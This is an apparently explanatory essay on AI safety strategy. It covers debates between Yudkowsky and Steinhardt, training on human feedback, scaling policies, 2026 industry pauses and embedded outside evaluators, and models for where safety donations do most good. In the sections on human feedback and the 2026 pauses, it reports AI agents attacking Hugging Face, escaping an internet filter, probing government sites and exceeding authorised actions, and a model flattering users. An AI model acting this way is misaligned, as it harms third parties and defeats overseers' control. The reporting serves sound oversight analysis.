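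By 2017 MIRI was making a less absolute claim. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, quotes its strategy from that year in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after the fact "without long, multi-year delays". On this view a developer could still add safety late if it was several years ahead of its rivals, but not if its lead was only a month or two. MIRI combined Yudkowsky's premise with outreach to companies, hoping to share its insights with the leading developers early enough for them to choose designs that were easier to align.

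### Steinhardt's sliding scale

On Steinhardt's sliding scale, a group that does more technical research can add safety later and with less persuasion.

Suppose a company is building an AI agent to manage customers' files, and a nonprofit wants to make sure it never deletes anything without permission. If the nonprofit reaches the engineers before they start, it can propose that the agent be able to delete files only through a separate program that asks the customer first. This takes almost no research. But the nonprofit has to convince the engineers at the right moment, and then do the same at every other company with similar plans.

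Now suppose the nonprofit arrives when the agent is finished and can run any command on the customer's computer. The nonprofit needs a way to recognise when the agent is about to delete something by an unexpected route, and a way to train the agent not to. These methods could take years of research, but once they work, the company can adopt them without redesigning its product, so the nonprofit has much less persuading to do.

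A group with good researchers but few industry contacts should therefore work on methods that companies can add late, while one that engineers already trust may do more good by getting involved early. An organisation that builds the system itself can add safety from the start without persuading any company, which helps explain why the idea appealed to people who expected the companies not to listen. Yudkowsky objected that methods that can be added late might not exist for a superintelligence, since a system cleverer than its checks could find a way around them.

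### Training on human feedback

Steinhardt predicted in 2013 that companies would work on part of the problem for commercial reasons. As people gave AI more complicated tasks, they would need ways to convey goals that nobody could write out by hand. He mentioned research in which a program watches an expert drive and infers the expert's goals. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years.

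Researchers made substantial progress in less than four years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward.

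OpenAI then used the method on language models it had already trained to predict text. In tests it published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic added training on written principles in December 2022. The leading developers now use human feedback, written principles or both to train models that have already acquired most of their abilities. This is close to what Yudkowsky thought would not work. Companies adopted it quickly because it also made their products more useful.

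Yudkowsky had warned, however, that an AI which learns what people approve of will also learn to fool them, since that wins approval too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both sides of the 2013 argument can cite this episode, because training on approval produced the failure Yudkowsky described, but OpenAI noticed it and reversed it.

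In August 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic test, which targeted ten kinds of failure and reduced all of them. That is good evidence for Steinhardt's view that people can correct a capable system after the fact. But researchers can only target failures they know about, and the failures they reduce may still happen. Yudkowsky worried mainly about failures that appear only once an AI is much more capable than the versions people tested.

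A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Someone on Steinhardt's side can say that the tests worked and that Amodei was right to link safety with usefulness, because few customers want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. Someone on Yudkowsky's side can answer that one of the richest developers in the world, with nearly a decade of experience in these methods, still couldn't make the model safe enough in time. They can add that the tests worked only because the model misbehaved while OpenAI was watching.

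Even good tests can come too late if developers run them only on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have prevented it. An AI can do harm inside a company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Some safeguards therefore have to be in place during training, before a nonprofit that waits for the public version can act.

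For today's models, Steinhardt has been mostly right. Developers have added a good deal of safety to systems they designed for capability, using methods that Christiano and Amodei, two participants in MIRI's circle, helped invent. This doesn't settle what will happen with a superintelligence, which was Yudkowsky's subject. Even if he is right, this does little for the case for building first, because a builder would need a safe design and nobody has one. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Soares thought their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. If adding safety to existing designs fails and nobody has a design that is safe from the start, the remaining option is to stop, as MIRI now argues.

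### Responsible scaling policies

Whether companies take advice that requires them to give something up is easier to check, because they have made several promises in public. The most influential began in September 2023, when a small group, the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (which became METR that December), proposed that every developer adopt a responsible scaling policy. The developer would state in advance which dangerous abilities it would test for, and which protections it needed before it built or released a model with those abilities. If the protections weren't ready, it would pause.

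Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier and thanked the team for its help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and governments helped spread the idea. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set their own thresholds. California later legally required large developers to publish such a framework.

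In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy, it therefore released the model with filters that block dangerous answers and with tighter security against theft. These measures used computing power and engineers' time, and Anthropic might have put them off if it had not committed to them beforehand.

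But Anthropic never had to keep the hardest part of its promise, which was to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since Anthropic and OpenAI have been close rivals for years, Anthropic will seldom have such a lead.

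Outsiders deserve most of the credit for the idea, but governments and competition did most to spread it. Competition also best explains why the pledge to pause disappeared, and no nonprofit was able to prevent that. The duty to publish regular risk reports survived, and outsiders can review those reports. METR examined the part of Anthropic's August 2026 report that deals with AI systems doing AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

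### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its new Superalignment team over the next four years. The team aimed to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2013, that it would be best to solve many of the hardest safety problems later, with help from more advanced AI. Yudkowsky had replied that there might not be time.

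The words "so far" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only about 2% of the total two years later. But *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything near the promised fifth. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

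The promise came about mainly because of senior staff. One of them, Sutskever, lost his influence after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI hadn't published a schedule or a way of counting the computing power, so outsiders couldn't show that it was breaking the promise until employees talked to a journalist. Rivals and governments seem to have had little to do with either the promise or its failure. A group that wins a similar commitment should ask the company to publish figures regularly from the start.

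### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. By 7 August OpenAI had paused any internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does well, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

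The next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

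Anthropic also held back, on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. A month later it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Incidents explain these decisions best. Each pause closely followed an incident and covered the activity that had gone wrong. The nonprofits' reports on Hugging Face can't have caused the August pause, because they came out eight days after OpenAI announced it. The investigators may still have influenced managers in private. Hugging Face had a clearer effect by going public before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. Investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general gave OpenAI more reason to be careful that autumn.

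The pauses also weaken the claim that no company can hold back alone. OpenAI stopped work while its rivals continued, and gave up a planned release while it was looking for investors. But most of the pauses whose length is known lasted only weeks, and a company can use idle chips for other work. The pauses show that a large developer will accept a short delay after a serious failure, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would accept a year's delay because a nonprofit had warned it of a danger that nobody had yet seen.

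### Employees who object

A company can ignore a nonprofit more easily than it can ignore its own engineers. Employees put their concerns in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but managers can carry on regardless, because signing a letter doesn't take anyone off a project the way resigning does. According to thezvi, Robert O'Callahan left Google in the autumn because his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought progress was already too fast. Google can replace one engineer, but it would find replacing a whole team much harder.

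Staff probably had more influence at Anthropic. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that Amodei called for slower development in September after researchers left his company and spoke publicly about their fears. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed it.

There is less sign that Anthropic itself slowed down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week METR investigation, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of that period came before Amodei's essay, so the figure isn't evidence that he ignored his own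 advice. But Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, and a company that had slowed sharply might have waited.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei, in his essay, and then Altman promised to bring in outside evaluators with "employee-like access". METR and Apollo had long wanted something like this. Outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release, through the same kind of connection that customers use. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff still had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

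Even the unusually open investigation of the Hugging Face attack was brief. Two people from METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one a minute would take one person about 146 eight-hour days, and the three investigators had 18 days on site between them. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned that these had much worse judgement than human researchers.

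The companies were less generous in private than in their announcements. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

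By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, and a week later it announced an agreement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators need to see confidential material because the company can't publish everything that bears on safety. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public.

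OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it names four partners: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the inner workings of models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its own part, and Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the terms for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

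| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model design |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
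| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and test the monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

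This falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones is harsher, though its publisher is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is glad the programme exists but thinks it breaks Altman's pledge. His judgement is fairer, because Apollo may publish unfavourable findings and say where OpenAI's restrictions limited them, which is more freedom than METR had in June.

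Employees may still be afraid to help outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, colleagues who heard about the dismissals have a reason to say less to evaluators. Von Arx thinks outsiders learn what they have missed by talking to staff.

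Another problem is that evaluators may have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that firms with other significant business at a company should not assess it. A nonprofit with its own donors has an advantage over Accenture here, if the company gives it access.

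Several kinds of pressure led to these agreements. The July attack made outside scrutiny urgent, the researchers who left Anthropic made it harder for Amodei to stay silent, and Altman followed a rival. In late September both companies signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators. California sued OpenAI the week the company announced its programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets OpenAI's reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure made it act, but OpenAI said only that the assessments support its commitments.

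The nonprofits had the most influence over the details. They had worked out what access they needed before the companies wanted them involved. METR published its conditions the day before Anthropic announced its agreement, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic's terms had begun to soften before Reuters revealed the dispute, so negotiation probably mattered more than bad publicity. A few dozen people at small organisations could not have made OpenAI or Anthropic grant access on their own, but once other events made the companies willing, these groups helped decide how much they would see.

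METR's investigation of Anthropic's research shows both the extent and the limits of such access. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that the investigation had begun earlier in the year and was separate from Amodei's pledge, so it isn't evidence that the pledge worked. Anthropic let METR interview researchers and see data on unreleased models, and METR published awkward findings while the company was preparing for its stock market listing. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show rivals how to go faster.

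His reason is plausible, since a published recipe for faster AI research would add to the danger METR was measuring. But it leaves readers to trust METR about evidence they can't check, and it leaves the response to Anthropic. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands under its scaling policy, along with new safety and security measures. If those measures delay a model or restrict how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, METR will have helped change what the company builds.

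## What the next dollar or researcher buys

A donor can't tell from METR's investigation of Anthropic what another gift to METR would achieve, because METR did the investigation without that gift. People have tried to calculate such marginal effects for AI safety since at least 2011, and their answers differ by factors of thousands.

### The estimate from 2011

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 LessWrong post, assumes that one researcher, drawn at random from everyone in the field, will have the key insight that leads to AGI, and that humanity survives only if this person takes safety seriously. On those assumptions, the best plan is to convince as many researchers as possible. A few blog posts had been enough to persuade some, while others would need a worried friend to argue with them for years. The author thought many in between would be persuaded if they kept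 seeing good safety papers in the journals they read, but those papers didn't exist yet.

The estimate used this formula:

reduction in risk per dollar = A × R / (100 × C)

A is the risk of catastrophe from AI, which the author put at 10%. R is the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would convince, 30%. C is the cost of one paper, $100,000, roughly what it cost to employ and manage a graduate student for a year. Spending $10 million on papers would therefore cut the risk from 10% to 7%, or by three billionths per dollar. With seven billion people alive, that is 21 expected lives saved per dollar. The author wrote "a little over two", apparently because of an arithmetic error.

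Even the smaller number looked suspiciously large to the author, who looked for a reason to cut it another thousandfold and couldn't find one. A speaker for the Singularity Institute had once made a similar claim, that $100 would save 800 lives. A couple of participants had drafted the minicamp model, and the institute did not endorse it.

Yudkowsky objected in a comment on the post that worrying about safety doesn't teach a researcher how to build a Friendly AI. That might take a completely different design, and the researcher might not be good enough to produce it. At best, the researcher would give up, and then the next one would destroy the world. He compared this to dealing cards until the ace of spades turns up, unless the people working on the ace of hearts solve their harder problem first. "All academic persuasion does is buy time", he wrote, and not much of it. He added that if concern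 were enough, he would have put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia instead of trying to assemble a team.

The author replied that a safety-conscious researcher would hand the project to experts on friendliness, and that academics could do much of the necessary research themselves if they thought it worthwhile. Another commenter considered getting academics to do this research the main benefit of persuasion, because universities had far more clever people than the institute would ever employ and already paid them to work on whatever interested them.

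Yudkowsky was right that the model treats a worried researcher as if she had already built a safe AI, but he underrated what people do once they are convinced. Christiano and Amodei were worried about advanced AI before they helped invent training on human preferences, which the leading developers now use.

A commenter called GuySrinivasan tried to quantify the objection. He thought it most likely that other researchers would soon have the same insight, so a careful one who held back would gain humanity a couple of years at best, which cut the estimate about tenfold. He then guessed that 2% of the convinced researchers would have an even chance of acting safely, 10% would have one chance in ten, and the rest one in a hundred. The average chance is about 3%, which cut the estimate another thirtyfold.

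Together these corrections reduce 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or about $14 a life. GiveWell's best charities need several thousand dollars to save a life, so the plan would still look far cheaper. The assumed 10% risk affects the estimate far more than these corrections do. One reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.000001%, in which case the original formula gives about $480,000 a life and the money would do more good building wells in Africa. The author had given no argument for 10%, and refining the rest of the formula could not make up for that.

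Other readers questioned the random draw because commercial and military rivals trade safety for speed, which makes a careless project more likely to finish first than its share of researchers would suggest. The commenter who raised this thought the same assumptions also exaggerated the prospects of a Friendly AI team in a basement. The price of a paper was doubtful too. In 2010 the institute had asked donors to fund a list of academic papers, but donors earmarked money for only two. Several papers came out much later than planned, and one outside author never delivered.

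*Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, a later post, describes how the institute looked for scientists who had abandoned a line of work, or turned to activism, because they feared its consequences. One was Michael Michaud, who resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence partly because of such worries. These cases show that warnings sometimes work, but not how often, because the institute looked only for people who had changed course.

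Later estimates often divide a whole field's effect by the number of people in it. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* explains why this overstates what the next recruit would add. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting a disaster, but 500 would already have had an 8% chance. The average researcher accounts for 0.01 percentage points of the total, but each of the second 500 adds only 0.004. Dividing a researcher's effect by their cost then allows a comparison with money. In an example under *Quant model for AI safety donations*, a researcher who costs $1 million lowers the risk by one in a million, or one in a trillion per dollar, which is a three-thousandth of the 2011 figure.

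### Building and outreach in one formula

The 2011 post considered only one strategy. To compare building with company outreach, suppose a small group can put $8 million, about what MIRI spends in a year, entirely into one or the other. Every number in this example is invented.

Building is worth the rise in the chance of being first, multiplied by the gain in safety if this group is first. The gain in safety is the amount by which the chance of catastrophe falls because this group got there and nobody else did. If $8 million raises the chance of being first by one in 100,000, and the group's system would halve the chance of catastrophe from certainty, the value is:

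0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005

Company outreach takes more steps. Somebody has to be first, the group must have persuaded that developer, and the developer must do something differently as a result. Outreach can also backfire, for example by giving a rich person the idea of founding another AI company. Its value is therefore:

(chance that the persuaded developer is first × chance that it changes course because of the outreach × gain in safety) − (chance of backfire × cost of backfire)

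If the developer has a 30% chance of being first and a 1% chance of changing course, and the change would lower the risk by two percentage points, the expected reduction in risk is 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00006. If the chance of backfire is 0.5% and a backfire would raise the risk by one percentage point, the expected harm is 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005. The net reduction is 0.00001, twice the value of building.

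For eight billion people, a probability of 0.00001 is 80,000 expected lives, or $100 a life, which is why some donors take such small probabilities seriously. But the risk of backfire cancels five-sixths of the benefit of outreach. If the chance of backfire is 0.55%, outreach is worth no more than building. Above 0.6%, outreach does more harm than good, and the group should do nothing rather than continue it.

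The table gives the value of outreach in units of 0.00001, so the example above comes to 1. Building is worth 0.5 throughout.

| Chance that the developer changes course | Backfire 0.3% | Backfire 0.5% | Backfire 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 1% | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2% | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare event to within a fifth of a percentage point, so with these inputs nobody could know whether outreach helps. A group has more influence over the chance that a company changes course. It may double that chance if it waits until the company has just had an accident and then brings a specific proposal. Outreach would then help on balance even at the worst backfire rate in the table. Most of the changes the companies made in 2026 came after something had gone wrong.

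The formula also helps to show which estimates the older disagreements were about. Yudkowsky expected very little from a developer that was merely more careful. If outreach improves safety by 0.002 instead of 0.02, its benefit falls to 0.000006, far less than the backfire term. Karnofsky doubted the value of building first. In 2012 he gave the institute's own system a better than 90% chance of ending in disaster, so the gain from being first could not exceed 0.1, even if everyone else's system were certain to be fatal. Building would then be worth at most 0.000001.

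The same calculation works for public outreach, except that 1 replaces the 0.3 because a law would bind every developer. If the law would produce the same two-point gain, a campaign needs only a 0.3% chance of causing it to pass to match the 0.00006 from company outreach. The risk of backfire needs a separate estimate, since a government that learns to fear AI may decide to build it first.

The comparison overstates the case for building because it leaves out the chance that the group's secret insights leak, that the group speeds up the race, or that it switches on something disastrous itself. The harm from a leak could easily outweigh a benefit of 0.000005.

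### Skills, timing and what a first attempt teaches

Donors can move money from mathematics to lobbying more easily than mathematicians can become lobbyists. If a mathematician is half as good as an experienced advocate at getting a company to change course, the top row of the table applies to her, and she would do harm at a backfire rate of 0.5%. The best use of the next dollar can therefore differ from the best use of the next researcher, and a group with five good theorists shouldn't turn them into campaigners just because campaigning scores higher in a formula.

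The model also values each strategy separately, although work on one often helps another. One reader of the 2011 post told Yudkowsky that even if the institute had to build Friendly AI itself, persuading academics might bring it money and some of the best people for the project. Redwood's research on control gave it something to offer the companies, and was probably one reason OpenAI asked it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

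The formula also leaves out timing. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may finish around 2032. If the decisive systems have an even chance of arriving before then, her expected contribution is halved, while a conversation with an engineer next month loses almost none of its value. Short time horizons count even more heavily against building, which needs years of preparation before it produces any benefit. Long horizons favour the work that Yudkowsky wanted, but they also give other people more time to do it without the donor.

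The largest omission is probably the value of learning. Suppose the group doesn't know how persuadable a developer is. There is one chance in three that outreach has a 2% chance of changing its course, and two chances in three that the figure is 0.5%. The average is 1%, so outreach chosen blindly is worth 0.00001, as before. Now let the group find out first, perhaps by making a small request and seeing whether the company grants it. In the good case it does outreach, worth 0.00007. In the bad case it builds, worth 0.000005. The expected value is:

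1/3 × 0.00007 + 2/3 × 0.000005 ≈ 0.000027

If the group knew the answer in advance, the same $8 million would be worth more than two and a half times as much. Real tests are less reliable than that, but a cheap one could still be the best thing the group buys that year. A commenter made a similar suggestion in 2011, that the institute or its allies in Oxford should pay for a systematic search for strategies before choosing one.

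### Warnings that drew people into building AI

How likely is a backfire? The history of DeepMind and OpenAI provides the best evidence, though the two companies illustrate different things.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010 on a "systems neuroscience approach to building AGI" at the Singularity Summit, the yearly conference of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (DeepMind, 2019). The investor Peter Thiel was an early funder of the institute (New Statesman, 2025), and Hassabis wanted his money. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house planning to interest him by talking about chess. It worked, and Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with a part in introducing them.

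Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's donors, also invested in DeepMind. In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

People around the institute gave DeepMind a place to speak, an introduction and some of its early capital, but Hassabis did not get the idea from them. He came to the conference to explain how to build AGI, and his co-founder Shane Legg had worked around 2000 for Webmind, a New York start-up with similar ambitions. The lesson for a small group is that gathering people who take AGI seriously also helps those who want to build it, whatever the speakers say.

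Concern about AI contributed more directly to the founding of OpenAI. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. In February of that year, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May, he proposed to Musk that someone other than Google should build it first.

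The founders' emails suggest that this worry was sincere. In a November 2015 message that OpenAI later released, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Someone who cared only about profit would have had little reason to plan this before announcing the organisation. Altman believed the warning and concluded that he should build advanced AI carefully.

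In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman can speak with authority about why he started OpenAI, but he knew less about DeepMind's fundraising. He may also have been teasing Yudkowsky a little, since Yudkowsky had spent months predicting that work like Altman's would kill everyone. Still, Altman's claim about OpenAI agrees with what he and Musk wrote in 2015, long before either had any reason to tease Yudkowsky.

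Defenders of outreach reply that these companies, or others much like them, would have appeared anyway, and they have a good deal of evidence. Google started its own deep learning group in 2011. The following year a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and after that investors didn't need Yudkowsky to tell them that AI might be important. People were also familiar with the idea of a dangerous superhuman machine long before MIRI existed. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* lists *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), and doubts that the AI safety movement deserves credit for making such worries mainstream.

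If films and falling computing costs would have produced the worry about AI without Yudkowsky, they would also have produced safety research without him, so his influence was small, both good and bad. Someone who claims that early warnings created the field of alignment research can't easily deny that those warnings also helped create OpenAI. In the formula, the chance of changing a developer's course and the chance of a backfire probably rise together, because both depend on how much people listen.

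Even if someone else would have started the race anyway, they might have started it several years later. If OpenAI brought the race forward by a year or two, the world lost whatever work safety researchers could have done in that time. That loss is not negligible, though it is smaller than the harm would be if OpenAI had been the only possible route to AGI.

In January 2023, the nonprofit Lightcone decided to close the offices it provided in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. The offices cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Lightcone's leaders had lost confidence in the wider community, partly after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They also feared that people worried about AI had done much to start the companies now racing to build it, and that helping the field grow indiscriminately might make matters worse.

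This evidence doesn't give us a percentage for the formula, because the two famous backfires are easy to remember and nobody has counted the people who heard the same warnings and became more careful or did nothing. Whatever the past rate of backfires was, it is probably too high for the next dollar. Musk and Altman heard an idea that few rich people then believed. In 2026 investors already know that AGI might be valuable, so another conversation with an engineer at Google is unlikely to give anyone the idea of building it. The danger is greater where the idea is still new, as it may be in the defence ministry of a country with no large AI project.

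### Where funders put their money

Funders seldom sort their grants into research, company-facing work and advocacy, and the categories overlap, but the largest sums they have announced give a rough picture of where the money goes. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety commitments, to Resolution and Redwood, are for technical research. Early in 2025, Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) also invited proposals for about $40 million of technical work. Some of this research is company-facing in practice, including Redwood's work on control. Coefficient has also paid METR and the research institute RAND to develop new ways of assessing AI systems.

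The money for political campaigns comes mostly from elsewhere. Resolution and Redwood together were promised about three times what Public First spent on the 2026 elections, but they may spend it over several years, while Public First spent its money in one election season. Part of this division of funding has nothing to do with marginal effects, because a charitable foundation couldn't pay for election campaigns even if it thought they were the best use of its money.

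As an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, thezvi thought the most valuable organisations were those that influence AI company or government policies in the right direction. He also favoured research outside mainstream machine learning, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners that MIRI once specialised in. He gave low priority to training new people because he saw plenty of good direct work to fund and expected other donors to pay for training. But he acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic employees might soon have a lot of money to donate, which would make it more valuable to have more good projects to fund.

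He said he spent well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still had to rely on rules of thumb, because he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. The fund's decisions therefore don't reflect precise estimates of marginal effect.

He warns donors against thinking only about the margin. Two nonprofits might each have one excellent project and several ordinary ones. The first pays for its excellent project itself and asks donors to fund the rest. The second spends its reserves on the ordinary projects and announces that the excellent one will close without donations. A donor who asks only what the next dollar buys will give to the second, and both groups will learn to put their best work at risk. He thinks that donors who insist on being the funder of last resort are exploiting everyone else.

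He advises small donors to use what they know personally. Large funders have usually found the obvious opportunities already, so a well-known project that still lacks money may lack it for a reason. A donor who knows a capable researcher with no reputation has an opportunity that large funders can't easily see. He recommends giving such people money without conditions, and says his own blog exists because of anonymous support of this kind.

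Conditions on funding can change what a dollar buys. In a comment reproduced with *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, somebody at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explained that a shortage of private donations forced the institute to apply for academic grants and do less relevant work to satisfy them. Potential donors might then see that work and decide the institute wasn't focused enough to fund. The commenter added that "a dollar's worth of research" has no fixed meaning, because so much depends on who gets the dollar.

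### When to split the money

Under the simple model, a small gift does the most good if all of it goes to the best option. A thousand dollars won't change how much good the next thousand would do, so splitting it between a better and a worse programme wastes part of it. Uncertainty alone doesn't change this. A donor who thinks outreach is probably better than research still gets the highest expected value by funding only outreach.

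Large donors run out of good uses for money within any one approach. A commenter under the 2011 post imagined giving away a billion dollars by following GiveWell's recommendations. He calculated that its top charities could absorb about $67 million before each extra dollar did noticeably less good, and he didn't know what he would do with the other $933 million.

Suppose that the value of each approach grows with the square root of what a donor spends on it, and that advocacy achieves twice as much as research for the same sum. Putting the whole budget into advocacy then gives a value of 2. An 80–20 split gives:

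2 × √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 2.24

The mixture is about 12% better, even though research is the weaker option throughout. If the two were equally good, the donor should split the money evenly and would gain about 41%.

Building doesn't follow this curve because training a leading model has a very high minimum cost, and a group that pays a fifth of it gets no leading model. Diversifying makes sense among approaches that achieve something at a small scale, such as research, testing and advocacy.

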